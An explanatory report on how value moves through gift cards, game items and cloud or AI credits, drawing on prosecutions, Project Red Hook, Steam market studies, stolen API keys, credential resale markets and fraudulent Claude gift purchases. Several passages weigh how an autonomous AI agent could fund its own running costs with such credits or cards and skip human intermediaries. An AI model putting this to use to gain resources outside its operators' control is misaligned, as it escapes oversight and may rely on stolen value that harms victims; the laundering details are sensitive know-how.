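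Missing details also cause gift card losses to be undercounted. Only 18% of the fraud reports in the 2024 data book include a payment method, and those reports account for about $5.4 billion of the $12.5 billion in total losses. Gift cards make up roughly 4% of the $5.4 billion. If a victim paid with a gift card but didn't mention it in the report, the loss counts towards all fraud but not towards gift card fraud.

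### From a card number to something useful

The FTC's *Open Letter On Gift Card Scams Against Older Adults* lists three ways scammers benefit from a card number: they redeem it for personal use, sell the unredeemed card, or redeem it for digital or physical products and sell those. All three can happen before victims realise they have been cheated. An FTC advisory committee on scams against older adults drew up the list with card sellers, processors and brands.

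The options differ in how much they depend on other people. A scammer can spend the card without a partner, but has to want something that the shop sells. Selling the card requires a buyer who will risk paying for a number that the issuer could freeze. Using the card to buy goods and reselling them avoids that risk for the final buyer, but someone has to buy, store and ship the goods.

The Los Angeles case combined the last two. Three defendants acquired more than 5,000 Target card numbers from a group in China calling itself "Magic Lamp", which sold gift card details through a messaging app. They passed the numbers to "runners" who bought electronics and other gift cards. According to the indictment, one defendant resold the electronics and used some of the proceeds to pay Magic Lamp.

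Victims had often bought these cards for $500 each, a quarter of the $2,000 daily limit that keeps a US closed-loop card exempt. At that price, 5,000 cards would total $2.5 million, close to investigators' conservative estimate of the amount laundered between June 2019 and November 2020. The per-card limit did not restrict the total the group could handle. The three received prison sentences of 15, 10 and eight years.

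### Jun Wang and $2.2 million in Walmart cards

Jun Wang ran a similar operation in Florida over almost the same period. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Found Guilty of Money Laundering Conspiracy* describes how Wang redeemed $2,285,039.81 in cards between June 2019 and June 2021, or about $95,000 a month. Victims around the United States had bought the cards after scammers contacted them online or by phone. Overseas conspirators sent Wang the card details electronically.

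Wang used victims' gift cards to buy other gift cards at Walmart and Sam's Club stores. This disguised where the money came from without turning it into cash. Wang often redeemed a card within hours of the victim's purchase, and sometimes within minutes, which left the issuer very little time to act.

A federal judge in Albany found Wang guilty of taking part in a money laundering conspiracy after a trial without a jury in December 2025, even though Wang had no direct contact with the victims. The FBI had secretly recorded Wang acknowledging that everyone involved knew the cards came from fraud. The charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

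The codes crossed borders as messages, but converting them still required a person who could visit American shops repeatedly for two years. Each visit created sales records.

### The New Hampshire warehouses

The second route is to buy goods with the cards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Indicted for Role in Gift Card Fraud Conspiracy* describes charges that a federal grand jury brought against Jinbin Ren in July 2026. Ren and others allegedly acquired cards stolen through romance scams, fraud against older people, hacking and theft. They allegedly used the cards to buy expensive electronics, sent these to Ren's warehouse in Salem, New Hampshire, and then to China, and arranged payments to each other in cryptocurrency.

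The IRS's *Chinese national indicted for role in gift card fraud conspiracy* (2026) adds that the group chose New Hampshire because it has no sales tax. Law enforcement searched the warehouse in 2024 and found iPhones bought with stolen cards. These remain allegations, and Ren is presumed innocent unless convicted.

Criminal groups in China obtained well over $100 million in gift cards through several kinds of fraud, according to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Nationals Sentenced to Federal Prison*. They sent the card data to small cells in the United States in exchange for cryptocurrency. Two members of a New Hampshire cell, Naxin Wu and Mengying Jiang, bought cards below face value and either spent them or passed them to others, including Mingdong Chen. Prosecutors held Jiang responsible for $3 million in cards, Wu for $1.4 million and Chen for $400,000.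 All three pleaded guilty and received sentences of between 24 and 60 months.

NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio station, reported in 2026 that police had identified at least 13 such warehouses in the state. Working with police, Apple found that it had shipped 46,364 products, worth $47 million, to one warehouse over ten weeks in the summer of 2025. Another site received $35 million in iPhones over the same period.

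Together, those two deliveries equal more than a third of the FTC's figure for 2025 gift card losses. Investigators believe stolen cards paid for the devices, though no court has established that for the whole $82 million. If they are right, the reported losses leave out a large part of what passes through gift cards. Much of the gap could come from drained or hacked cards, whose owners never paid a scammer and may never have filed a report.

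### What Project Red Hook found

Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, set up Project Red Hook in December 2023. ProPublica reported that the name refers to the hooks that hold cards in shop displays and to the suspects' ties to China. The project began with card draining, but its investigators found that the same buyers were receiving the proceeds of both crimes.

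Homeland Security Investigations' *Cornerstone June 2024 Issue #53* (2024) reports that in the telephone version of the scam, callers based in India sell the card codes to Chinese money laundering organisations for part of their value. The organisations also collect balances from tampered cards. Their teams in the United States spend the codes and balances on consumer goods, which others export for resale. This division of work means that callers don't need contacts in American shops and launderers don't need to speak to victims.

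The investigators divide the work into six roles: takers, tamperers, placers, balance checkers, redeemers and exporters. One person may fill more than one role. The bulletin says a cell often has only two to four members and can commit millions of dollars in fraud within weeks.

Arrests under the project rose from 83 by June 2024 to 200 by July 2025, according to the agency's bulletin and Homeland Security Investigations' *Project Red Hook* (2025), a conference presentation. The presentation puts losses to consumers and retailers at more than $1 billion and the number of victims in the tens of thousands. This total is not directly comparable with the FTC's because it includes retailers' losses and covers more than one year. PYMNTS's *Gift Cards Provide ‘Perfect Exit’ for Criminal Syndicates* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report, also describes the $1 billion as fraud involving stolen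 card data and digital wallets, so some of it may not involve gift cards.

The presentation also says the schemes appear to be part of Chinese economic and "hybrid" warfare against the United States, but it offers little evidence. Prosecutors describe people working for profit, often with thin margins and low pay.

### The people, shops and resale buyers involved

The workers who handled cards and phones earned very little of the money. Donghui Liao, arrested at a Florida Target, told police that an employer found online had mailed the cards and paid 30 cents for each one returned to a rack, ProPublica reported. Liao later pleaded guilty to possessing more than 6,100 unauthorised cards in a scheme to defraud consumers and retailers of $1.9 million, according to ICE's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Gift Card Fraud Scheme*. At 30 cents each, 6,100 cards would have earned Liao about $1,830.

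NHPR found that warehouse workers in New Hampshire received $5 to $10 for each phone they repackaged. The products Apple counted at the largest site were worth about $1,000 each on average, so repackaging cost at most about 1% of their value. The networks need a lot of this labour. A Concord detective estimated that hundreds of people, possibly thousands, were involved internationally.

The other main cost is the discount on the cards. The callers accept part of the face value, and Wu and Jiang also bought cards below face value, though the Justice Department did not say by how much in its announcement. This discount is the conversion loss, the share of value lost when someone exchanges one store of value for another. The discount pays whoever buys the card for turning a balance at one American shop into something they can sell elsewhere. Adam Parks, who leads Project Red Hook, said that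 trade between the United States and China gives these groups "the perfect exit".

Some people in the chain may not know that the goods were bought with stolen cards. A lawyer for Yi Sun, whom county prosecutors accused of helping to run two warehouses, told NHPR that Sun was an ordinary worker who had not noticed anything odd. The prosecutors dropped the charges after they could not arrange with federal agents for evidence to be handed over. Another defence lawyer pointed out that Apple had not reported any of the seized products as stolen. Apple had been paid for them, though with stolen cards.

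Shops are in an awkward position. They sell the cards, accept them as payment and hand over goods that are easy to resell, all as part of normal business. They also have the records that investigators need. The New Hampshire case appears to have begun when someone in Alabama told police that a gift card they had bought had just been used at a Walmart in Concord, about 1,200 miles away. Although the card had no name attached to it, the purchase had a time and place, and police traced it to Chen. Papers found during that investigation led them to a warehouse in Salem.

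Some launderers resell the cards. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Shutting Down America's Largest Illicit Online Gift Card Marketplace* (2024) describes an operation against a website with more than $22 million in stolen cards. ProPublica reported that the Canadian man who ran the site was sentenced to prison in 2023. Legal card exchanges also sell gift cards, and a buyer cannot tell from a working card number how the seller got it.

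Software could take over only some of these jobs. Card numbers are already sent electronically, and software could check balances and order goods online. But someone still has to put tampered cards back on racks, receive thousands of phones and take the boxes to a courier. The networks need those workers because they want money they can spend anywhere. If an AI agent had a card for a seller whose digital services it could use directly, it would not need the runners, the warehouse or the exporter, but it would still have to get the card from someone.

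## How have game currencies and items been used to launder money?

Game currencies and items exist only as entries in a game company's database, so laundering money through them doesn't require the warehouses and couriers that the gift card launderers needed for the phones they bought with card balances. Writers on financial crime have suspected for more than a decade that criminals launder money this way. In 2019 a large game company said that fraud networks were cashing out through its items, but confirmed cases are much rarer than warnings.

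### How a game item gets a price

In the shooting game Counter-Strike, a "skin" changes how a weapon looks but has no effect on play. One sold for more than $500,000 in 2023, according to *Banking in video games and virtual worlds*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, published in April 2024.

Scarcity is part of the explanation. Valve, which makes Counter-Strike and runs the large online game shop Steam, controls how many copies of each item exist. It does not replace stolen items, partly because extra copies would lower the value of existing ones.

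Even a scarce item has no market price unless its owner can transfer it. Steam's Community Market lets players sell items to each other, but it pays them in Steam Wallet funds, which they cannot withdraw. *CSTrader* (2026), which presents a testbed for AI trading in Counter-Strike items, puts Steam's fee at roughly 15% of each sale. Valve also blocks players from trading an item for seven days after they acquire it, to slow fraud, laundering and automated trading.

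Sellers can get cash for their items through outside websites, but not through Steam. The buyer pays through the website, and the seller hands over the item inside the game or on Steam, then withdraws the money to a bank account or digital wallet.

Some publishers pay out cash themselves, on poor terms. Roblox, a platform where players build games for each other, bans direct transfers of its currency, Robux, but a player can buy an item that another player has made. At the rates the CFPB reported, $1,000 bought 100,000 Robux. If the buyer spent them all on one item, its maker received 70%, or 70,000 Robux, and could cash those out for $245, a loss of about 75%. Creators withdrew $740.8 million in 2023. Honest creators accept these terms because they are selling their work, but for someone who only wants to move money, the route makes sense mainly if the money was stolen.

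### The Counter-Strike keys

Counter-Strike players buy keys from Valve to open sealed containers that hold a random item. The blog Moneyness explains that keys worked well as a currency because Valve sold them at a fixed price, while the prices of skins moved up and down.

In October 2019 Valve stopped players from trading or selling newly bought CS:GO keys. Its announcement, quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Money laundering prompts Valve to halt CS:GO in-game key sales*, said that most key trades had once been between legitimate customers, but that "worldwide fraud networks" had recently begun using keys to "liquidate their gains". Valve believed that nearly all purchased keys that were later traded or sold came from fraud.

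This claim leaves out keys that players bought and used to open containers. Valve also didn't give the number of keys, a dollar amount or an explanation of how it reached its conclusion. But Valve sells the keys, so it presumably learns when a bank reverses a payment because the card was stolen. It also earned fees on market sales, which gave it little reason to exaggerate.

Under the new rule, a key still opens a container but can never leave the account used to buy it. KitGuru reported that keys bought before 28 October 2019 stayed tradeable. Valve acknowledged that the change would hurt some legitimate users. The rule closed only one route, since players could still sell other Counter-Strike items, and items from other Valve games, on outside websites.

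Nobody outside Valve knows exactly what the networks were doing. Moneyness suggested that money from prepaid card scams was moved through Steam gift cards, but its author admitted to guessing. Stolen credit cards would fit Valve's wording just as well, and they were the favoured explanation in an earlier case involving another Valve game, Team Fortress 2. PC Gamer's *Investigation of TF2 Earbud trading may have uncovered major organized fraud* describes someone who bought thousands of keys at $2.49 each, swapped 28 to 30 at a time for a virtual item called Earbuds, and sold each of those for roubles at a loss of about $47, roughly two-thirds of what the keys had cost. No ordinary trader would keep taking that loss, but a thief using stolen cards would have paid nothing for the keys and would still profit.

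### What trade records can prove

The most detailed attempt to find laundering in Steam's public data is by Cooke and Marshall (2024), in *Money laundering through video games, a criminals’ playground*. They took Counter-Strike trades from five days in August 2020, with anonymous codes for buyers and sellers, and looked for unusual frequencies and quantities. Blazewicz, in *Money Laundering on Steam*, reports the main figures:

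- One item changed hands more than 71,000 times, or 14.1% of all trades, which implies about 500,000 trades in total. Cooke and Marshall did not consider this suspicious.
- The busiest seller made over 6,000 sales, about one every 72 seconds for five days and nights.
- The ten busiest sellers accounted for 4.5% of trades.
- Four accounts ranked among the top ten both as buyers and as sellers.

Some sellers also repeatedly sold the same item at the same price to the same buyer. Cooke and Marshall concluded that bots were almost certainly involved, and that the busiest accounts were used either to manipulate the market or for "some other activity". In their abstract, they say only that these accounts may be involved in laundering and could warrant further investigation.

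That caution is justified, because a dealer who uses bots to buy cheaply and sell at a small profit would also trade at all hours, on both sides of the market and at repeated prices. The anonymous codes hide whether two accounts have the same owner. Steam's records also don't show the most important step, since a seller who wants cash has to get it outside Steam. The sample dates from ten months after Valve's rule change, so it cannot confirm or refute what Valve said about new keys.

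Prices might be a better sign of laundering than trade counts, and Cooke and Marshall suggest studying them next. Blazewicz mentions players who noticed items worth a few cents, or at most several dozen dollars, selling for several hundred dollars. An ordinary trader has no reason to overpay that much. Such a sale could be a way to move money between two accounts, but it could also be a scam or the settlement of a private debt.

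A second study, *Suspicious Financial Activity in the Context of In-Game Asset Exchange Marketplace* (2024), used 18,157 records from 38 sellers on a third-party trading site. One of its tests flags the most active 5% of buyer and seller pairs, so it would flag some pairs even if every trade were innocent. The most purchases it found between one buyer and one seller in a day was 22. It also found two cases of users selling back and forth to each other, which is a better warning sign but could still be ordinary trading.

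To prove laundering, an investigator would have to show that the money came from a crime and trace it to whoever collected it. That requires payment records, the identities behind the accounts and the outside website's payout records, which are split between the game company and the website.

### Fraud in games and the displacement argument

Anton Moiseienko and Kayla Izenman examined the evidence in *Gaming the System* (2019), written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They raise the idea of displacement, in which criminal money moves to another part of the economy when regulators tighten the rules for one. Games are a plausible destination because game companies handle billions of dollars in small purchases but have no universal anti-money-laundering duties, as Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund point out in *Gaming the system* (2026).

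Moiseienko and Izenman write that if criminal money has poured into games, it would be a very good demonstration of displacement. Testing this would require figures for criminal money in games before and after controls tightened elsewhere, and they give none. Valve's remark that fraud networks had "recently shifted" to keys fits the idea, but Valve did not say what they had shifted from. Reported scam losses in the United States point the other way, since far more of that money moved through banks than through gift cards.

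Many other crimes involving games are well documented. Thieves have bought V-bucks, the currency of the game Fortnite, with stolen card details and resold them at a discount. Another group created Apple accounts automatically, used stolen cards to buy items in mobile games and sold the items for cash. The security company FireEye alleged that Chinese hackers had generated tens of millions of dollars' worth of one game's currency in under three hours and probably sold it. RUSI takes all these examples from investigators and security firms.

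Some cases have also gone to court. *Gaming Money* (Carrillo, 2026) describes a group that wrote bots to log thousands of football matches within seconds, earning "FIFA coins" that the group sold for over $16 million. A fourth defendant was convicted in 2016. Because the bots generated the coins, the scheme defrauded the publisher from the start.

Whether any of this counts as laundering depends on the definition. Moiseienko and Izenman define laundering broadly as moving or otherwise using criminal proceeds. That covers reselling V-bucks bought with a stolen card, and even the case of a man who stole $4.8 million from his employer and spent $1 million of it on a mobile game. Regulators worry about a narrower kind of laundering, in which, for example, a drug dealer puts money into a game and an accomplice takes it out in another country. Moiseienko and Izenman knew of no confirmed case of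 that kind.

The idea goes back to Jean-Loup Richet's *Laundering Money Online* (2013), which drew on messages in hacker forums. These messages show that criminals discussed the method, but they don't show how often criminals used it. Richet later said "It is not a common behavior" in PC Gamer's *How microtransactions and in-game currencies can be used to launder money*.

Later publications make more confident claims but add little evidence. The CFPB wrote in 2024 of a "proliferation" of money laundering on gaming platforms, citing academic work and a generic description of the method, but did not estimate how much laundering occurs. Lawfare's *Video Games Might Matter for Terrorist Financing* says the risk is not hypothetical, then lists games through which criminals have "allegedly" laundered money. Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund's article, which a UN crime research institute published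 in January 2026, comes fairly close to an official assessment. It describes several methods but gives no amounts or prosecuted cases. European consumer authorities opened a coordinated action against nine game companies in September 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026) describes it as concerning how the companies sell and price their currencies.

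Most documented cases involve fraud or theft followed by resale, some worth millions of dollars each. Valve's statement is good evidence that this happened on a significant scale in one market. The claim that criminals also use games to launder money from crimes elsewhere still rests largely on the fact that it would be possible. Few investigators may have looked for it, so it could be more common than the record suggests. Moiseienko and Izenman thought that imposing full anti-money-laundering rules on games without further evidence would go too far, and little published since gives a reason to disagree.

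### Linden dollars

Valve made its keys harder to use for laundering by stopping players from transferring them. Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, kept its currency transferable and took on financial duties instead. In Second Life, an online world that opened in 2003, residents buy and sell with Linden dollars, which they can officially exchange for US dollars. In 2013, the company put the total value of Second Life transactions over ten years at $3.2 billion.

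Linden Lab had registered with the US authorities as a money services business several years before most users took any notice, according to RUSI. In July 2019 it announced that every user would have to register with Tilia, a subsidiary that was licensed in 46 states and had to verify customers and report suspicious transactions. Some users worried on the company's forum that cashing out would become harder. By the time of the CFPB report, Tilia managed users' US dollar balances, charged 5% on each withdrawal and took about 30 days to process a user's first withdrawal.

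A Second Life resident can earn and spend inside the game much as in any other, but must go through a regulated firm to cash out officially. Between 2011 and 2013, people could also convert Linden dollars unofficially by trading them for Bitcoin on outside websites.

Registration also did not make the currency independent of its issuer, Linden Lab, which adjusts how fast the supply of Linden dollars grows. Reason (2015) attributes a 2007 banking crisis in Second Life to a sudden gambling ban and a large theft from a virtual stock exchange.

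### The price fall of October 2025

Until October 2025, Counter-Strike players could get a knife or gloves, the rarest class of item, only by opening containers or buying from someone else. Valve then let players exchange five Covert skins, the next rank down, for a knife or gloves. Knives became easier to obtain, and their prices collapsed.

Harbinson (2025), in *Counter-Strike skins market loses $2bn of value overnight*, reported on 23 October that the estimated value of all Counter-Strike skins had fallen overnight from a record $6 billion to $4.1 billion. Outlook Respawn's *CS2 Skin Market Loses $1.7 Billion in Value After Valve Update* (2025) gives a slightly smaller fall of 29%. These totals value a huge stock of items at current prices, though most were not for sale, so they overstate how much cash owners could have received.

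The prices of single items are more reliable. Hypebeast's *$2 Billion USD Wiped From 'Counter-Strike 2' Market Due to Game Update* (2025) reports that a standard Flip Knife dropped from just under $600 to about $275. One Covert pistol skin rose from about $12 to over $85, because players could now exchange five such skins for a knife. Some owners made a lot of money that week, but only by luck, since Valve seems to have given no warning.

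Valve did this without deleting an item or freezing an account, and its terms allow it to change the market as it likes. Under those terms, Valve also doesn't recognize transfers made outside Steam, as *CS2 Skin Market Crash* (2025) notes, so a buyer who paid cash on another website has no claim against Valve. An AI agent that had put $600 meant for running costs into a Flip Knife would have lost more than half of it, and if it had bought the knife that week, the seven-day lock would have stopped it from trading it.

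2game.info's *Steamマーケットで出品中の値段を変えられるように 監視リストも追加* (24 November 2026) reported that developers can now set their own fee rate for sales of their games' items on the Steam market, with a cap on each sale. Valve did not say which games would change their rates. The change gives issuers another means of control, because a developer that raised its fee would reduce what every seller of its items receives, even if prices stayed the same.

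## How do cloud and AI credits become tradable value?

Counter-Strike items have a market because Valve lets players transfer them. AI and cloud companies forbid customers from selling or transferring compute credits, but people trade them anyway. The credits usually stay in the account that received them, and the buyer pays to use them.

### Where credits come from and how they run out

Customers buy many credits in advance. Anthropic can require prepayment for some services under its *Supplemental Credit Terms*, and OpenAI and Google also sell prepaid balances. Providers give other credits away to attract business. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers new customers $100 in promotional credits and more if they complete certain activities. The largest free balances go to startups, researchers and nonprofits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 and Anthropic offers them up to $100,000,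 according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026).

Language model providers charge by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes (unrelated to crypto tokens). Newer and more complex models cost more per token. On the prepaid plan for its Gemini models, Google deducts the cost from the balance in near real time. When the balance reaches zero, every API key linked to that billing account stops working at once.

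Other accounts have no balance to run out, because the provider bills for usage later. *Token Jacking*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers set no usage limit, to avoid interrupting customers' work.

The billing method affects how much a stolen key can cost the customer. A thief can take only what is left in a prepaid balance, unless the customer has turned on automatic reloading, which charges a saved card whenever the balance runs low. On an account billed after use, the theft can continue until someone notices.

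The table compares four sets of terms, including OpenAI's *Service credit terms* and Google Cloud's *Supplemental Paid Credit Terms*.

| Credits | How customers get them | When they expire | Can customers sell or transfer them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Purchase or promotion | After one year, unless OpenAI specifies otherwise | No; OpenAI may cancel the credits and close the account |
| Anthropic | Purchase or promotion | After one year; promotional credits may have another date | No |
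| Google, for the Gemini API | Purchase | After 12 months, or when the agreement ends | No |
| AWS promotional credits | Promotion or grant | On a date set at issue; one year for research and nonprofit grants | No, but accounts in one AWS Organization may share them |

Refunds are rare. Google gives one if a customer switches to paying after use, and OpenAI gives one only where the law requires it. An agent would also normally have about a year to use a large balance, so credits are a poor way to save.

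### What the terms say about resale

OpenAI's terms, updated in January 2026, ban selling, giving away or trading credits. They also state that credits have no equivalent value in ordinary money and do not act as a substitute for it. The wording closely follows FinCEN's 2013 description of convertible virtual currency, so OpenAI's lawyers probably wanted to keep credits out of that category. But regular trade between strangers could still give credits a market price, as with game currencies.

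AWS promotional credits are void if anyone sells them or if the customer opened the account only to get them. AWS can also demand repayment of credits used in breach of its terms.

These rules give providers strong grounds for cancelling credits, but providers have to detect the breach first. When a customer gives someone else an API key, the provider's ledger records no transfer of credits. The balance falls just as it would if the customer were using the service heavily.

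### Why an agent may not need cash

An agent with $1,000 in credits at a provider whose services it needs can spend the full amount on its own running costs, whereas the gift card launderers sell to a dealer at a discount.

Credits can be spent on fewer things than money, though. Google's prepaid Gemini credits do not pay for its other cloud services, so an agent using them would need another way to pay for the server its software runs on. AWS credits can pay for servers and, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, for language models through Amazon's Bedrock service.

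Without authorisation from AWS, customers also can't use promotional credits to mine cryptocurrency, which would turn the credits into money almost directly, or to pay for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for hiring people to do small online tasks. An agent could therefore normally use the credits for computing but not to hire people through Amazon.

A legitimate balance also needs an account. AWS requires a valid credit card even from customers who only want to redeem free credits, and Okta reports that Anthropic began checking some new customers' identity documents in 2026. Someone using another customer's API key avoids these requirements, so the provider may know who owns the account but not who is using it.

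### Three weeks of unnoticed use at METR

In March 2026 an intruder took an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The key gave access only to publicly available models. METR (2026) reported that the intruder used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day.

The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the $600,000 as commercial value rather than a direct financial loss.

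METR gave three reasons for not noticing:

- Its staff run very large tests and were used to odd error messages, including warnings about heavy use that often turned out to be spurious.
- Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the developer had refused because of usage limits.
- METR was not paying for the credits, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and it had no way to set a limit on that kind of key.

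The first two reasons are particular to an organisation with unusual traffic, but the third applies much more widely. An unexpected bill is a crude but effective way to detect misuse, and users with free credits don't get one. The people most likely to hold large free balances, such as startups and researchers, may also be the least likely to notice someone else spending them.

Once METR realised that the extra use was not part of a test, it found the source, replaced the key and told the developer. It has since added spending alerts where it can. The case shows that a stranger can run models on a large scale for weeks on someone else's account, but that access can end as soon as the account holder investigates the extra use.

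METR was describing outside attackers, not AI agents that had escaped from its tests. It does not report what the intruder did with the access. In May, other attackers made heavy use of agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR had received a tip that they seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. It found no sign that they reached any non-public data.

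### Bills of $82,314 and nearly $1 million

A three-person software team in Mexico was billed after someone used its key for Google's AI services to run up $82,314.44 in charges over 11 and 12 February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*. The team usually spent $180 a month, so the charges equaled about 38 years of its normal spending.

Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* takes its details from a developer's Reddit post. Google's support staff cited the principle of shared responsibility, under which customers have to protect their own keys. The team tried to negotiate, but Google had not offered to reduce the bill at the time of the report.

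Another customer described a $6,909 bill in a forum post, *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*. According to the post, Google's support team replied that any use not caused by Google's error generally counts as "valid usage", even if the customer never intended it.

On 16 March 2026, about a month after the Mexican team's loss, Google let developers set monthly spending caps on the Gemini API for the first time. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) links the timing to a separate billing bug that had charged some developers more than $70,000 for services they never used. A cap would still have limited the Mexican team's loss in February.

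Larger customers can lose more. Unit 42 reports helping unnamed organisations whose exposed credentials ended up in a resale service within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped it. It says that organisations have very little chance of recovering AI service charges, and that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

### The market in resold access

The stolen credentials in Unit 42's cases went to what it calls "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to AI models. A reseller collects keys or accounts, passes customers' requests through them and sends back the answers. The AI company can see which accounts the requests come from, but may not see who sent them.

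Many resellers also issue their own credits, which Unit 42 says customers can buy anonymously. The reseller is then a small, informal issuer with its own prices and ledger. Its credits may work with models from several companies, which makes them more flexible than the cloud or AI credits behind them. Someone with crypto can buy access to models this way without an account at any AI company.

In *LLMjacking*, an article for the security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) traces the theft of model access to May 2024 and argues that it had become an industry by early 2026. Morin's main evidence for a commercial marketplace is an investigation by another company, Pillar Security, so the two accounts are not independent.

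Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe that investigation in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Pillar set up decoy systems that looked like poorly protected AI services and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel linked some of this activity to a marketplace that advertised on chat platforms, offered models from more than 30 providers and charged 40% to 60% less than the official price.

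The 35,000 sessions were attempts to get into Pillar's decoys, so they don't measure how many real systems attackers entered or how much access anyone sold. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed aimed more at companies' internal systems than at reselling models. The marketplace took PayPal as well as crypto, so some customers were paying through a regulated firm.

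Okta, which sells login and sign-up security, found resellers that relied on free credits instead of stolen keys. One advertised that it used bonus credits, such as the $100 from AWS, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token. A mistake in its setup revealed 881 users, 872 of them active. Another claimed to use credits meant for startups and had fewer than 1,000 users. These are small businesses, but Okta thinks the services it found are a fraction of the total.

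The supply of free credits depends on how easily someone can open many accounts. At an AI video company with a free trial, Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Its research post gives the period as three years, but Kirk's summary gives it as one month, so the rate is unknown. Okta does not report how many attempts succeeded.

Smaller software companies have the same problem when they build a product on someone else's model. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) describes losing tens of thousands of dollars in a year at ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers. People farmed its free trials, resold its promotional codes and used the product for general computing. Vo eventually ended free trials. If a product like this answers enough requests, someone can resell the answers, even though its customers may never see the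 word "credits".

Palo Alto Networks, Sysdig, Pillar and Okta all sell protection against the problems they describe, so they have a reason to emphasise the largest losses and attack counts. But they also see incidents that victims would prefer to keep private, and METR's own account confirms that thefts on this scale happen. Their claims that this is now a large industry are harder to check.

### What buyers actually get

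*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the access comes from, and found them in the code of 187 research papers. Many buyers are evidently ordinary researchers who want lower prices or live where the official service is unavailable. The study did not establish whether any of the access was stolen.

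Of the 17 services, 15 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four had closed by the time of writing, and a customer with money in one of them would have had nobody obvious to complain to.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 connections to models at three of the services by comparing the answers with each model's known patterns. Eleven failed this identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical exam questions, one of Google's Gemini models scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Failed checks do not prove that a reseller deliberately swapped the model, and the results may not apply to the other 14 services. But resellers have an incentive to substitute a cheaper model, and customers would struggle to notice.

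An autonomous agent that relied on a reseller's model for its reasoning could itself become less capable if the reseller secretly substituted a different model. The reseller could also read everything the agent sent, and might disappear with the agent's balance.

### Claude gift subscriptions bought on victims' cards

Some intruders have used AI accounts to buy gift subscriptions they can resell. In May 2026 The Guardian reported that subscribers to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were finding charges for gift subscriptions they had never bought. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* (2026), a summary of the article, describes how intruders got into customers' accounts, bought gifts with the saved payment card and sent the codes to email addresses they controlled. They could then sell the codes, often for crypto.

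One victim, whom The Guardian called David Duggan, paid $20 a month for Claude and found two charges of $200. A third charge failed because it needed extra confirmation. Other users reported ten charges of £18, or three of €216.

PYMNTS attributes the fraud to weaker checks on gift purchases than on account changes, and says nobody breached Anthropic's systems. Anthropic responded that it was adding protections and cancelling subscriptions when it identified scams. Cancelling a subscription may not help the cardholder and, like freezing a gift card, could hurt someone who bought a code without knowing where it came from.

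In June a man from Martinez, California, reported hundreds of euros in fraudulent gift purchases. He blamed another company's add-on. ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the Claude app itself was not the cause. Maxwell's *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On* (2026) adds that Anthropic agreed to reimburse him after reporters asked about the case.

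These thefts began with a bank card, on a regulated payment system. The bank knew the cardholder, and the extra confirmation on Duggan's third charge worked as intended. After the purchase, however, the value was in a code that anyone could use. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions* (2026) describes a warning from Anthropic about other intruders, who used up the allowances in customers' accounts instead of obtaining codes.

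By late 2026 OpenAI was introducing credit gifts. Under OpenAI's *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*, a paying subscriber can buy credits and receive a link to share. Anyone with the link and an eligible ChatGPT account in the same currency can redeem it within 30 days. OpenAI says the links are not gift cards, prepaid cards or stored value, but they work much like a gift card until someone redeems them. Even if FinCEN treated them as prepaid access, a gift below $2,000 could well be exempt.

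The design limits trading. Each link works once, and the credits cannot move again after someone redeems it. OpenAI can demand further verification and may refund purchases that the cardholder did not authorise. A link could change hands several times in 30 days, but it would be a poor long-term store of value.

### List price, resale price and the victim's loss

Reports about stolen credits often group dollar figures that measure different things. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, for example, lists METR's $600,000 with two large bills as evidence that theft increases what customers pay, although METR received no such bill.

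Suppose a reseller's customers use $1,000 worth of a model at the official price. They would pay $400 to $600 at the discounts Cohen and Fogel found, or $50 to $150 at the cheapest service Okta described. If the reseller used a stolen key, the key's owner might still receive a bill for the full $1,000. With free credits, nobody would receive a bill, and the provider would bear the cost of running the model.

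| Case | Value at list price | Known resale price | Who bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 | None reported | The developer supplied the computing; METR did not pay for it |
| Mexican software team | $82,314 | None reported | The team faced the full bill |
| Unit 42's case | Nearly $1 million | None reported | The organisation whose credentials the thieves used faced the charges |
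| Resold AWS bonus credits | $100 for a new account | 5% to 15% of list price | Mainly the cloud provider |
| Duggan's gift subscriptions | $400 for two | None reported | The cardholder, unless someone refunded the charges |

If METR's intruder had resold all $600,000 at Cohen and Fogel's rates, they would have received $240,000 to $360,000, but only $30,000 to $90,000 at the cheaper service's rates. A victim's loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a thief earns or how much money moves through the market.

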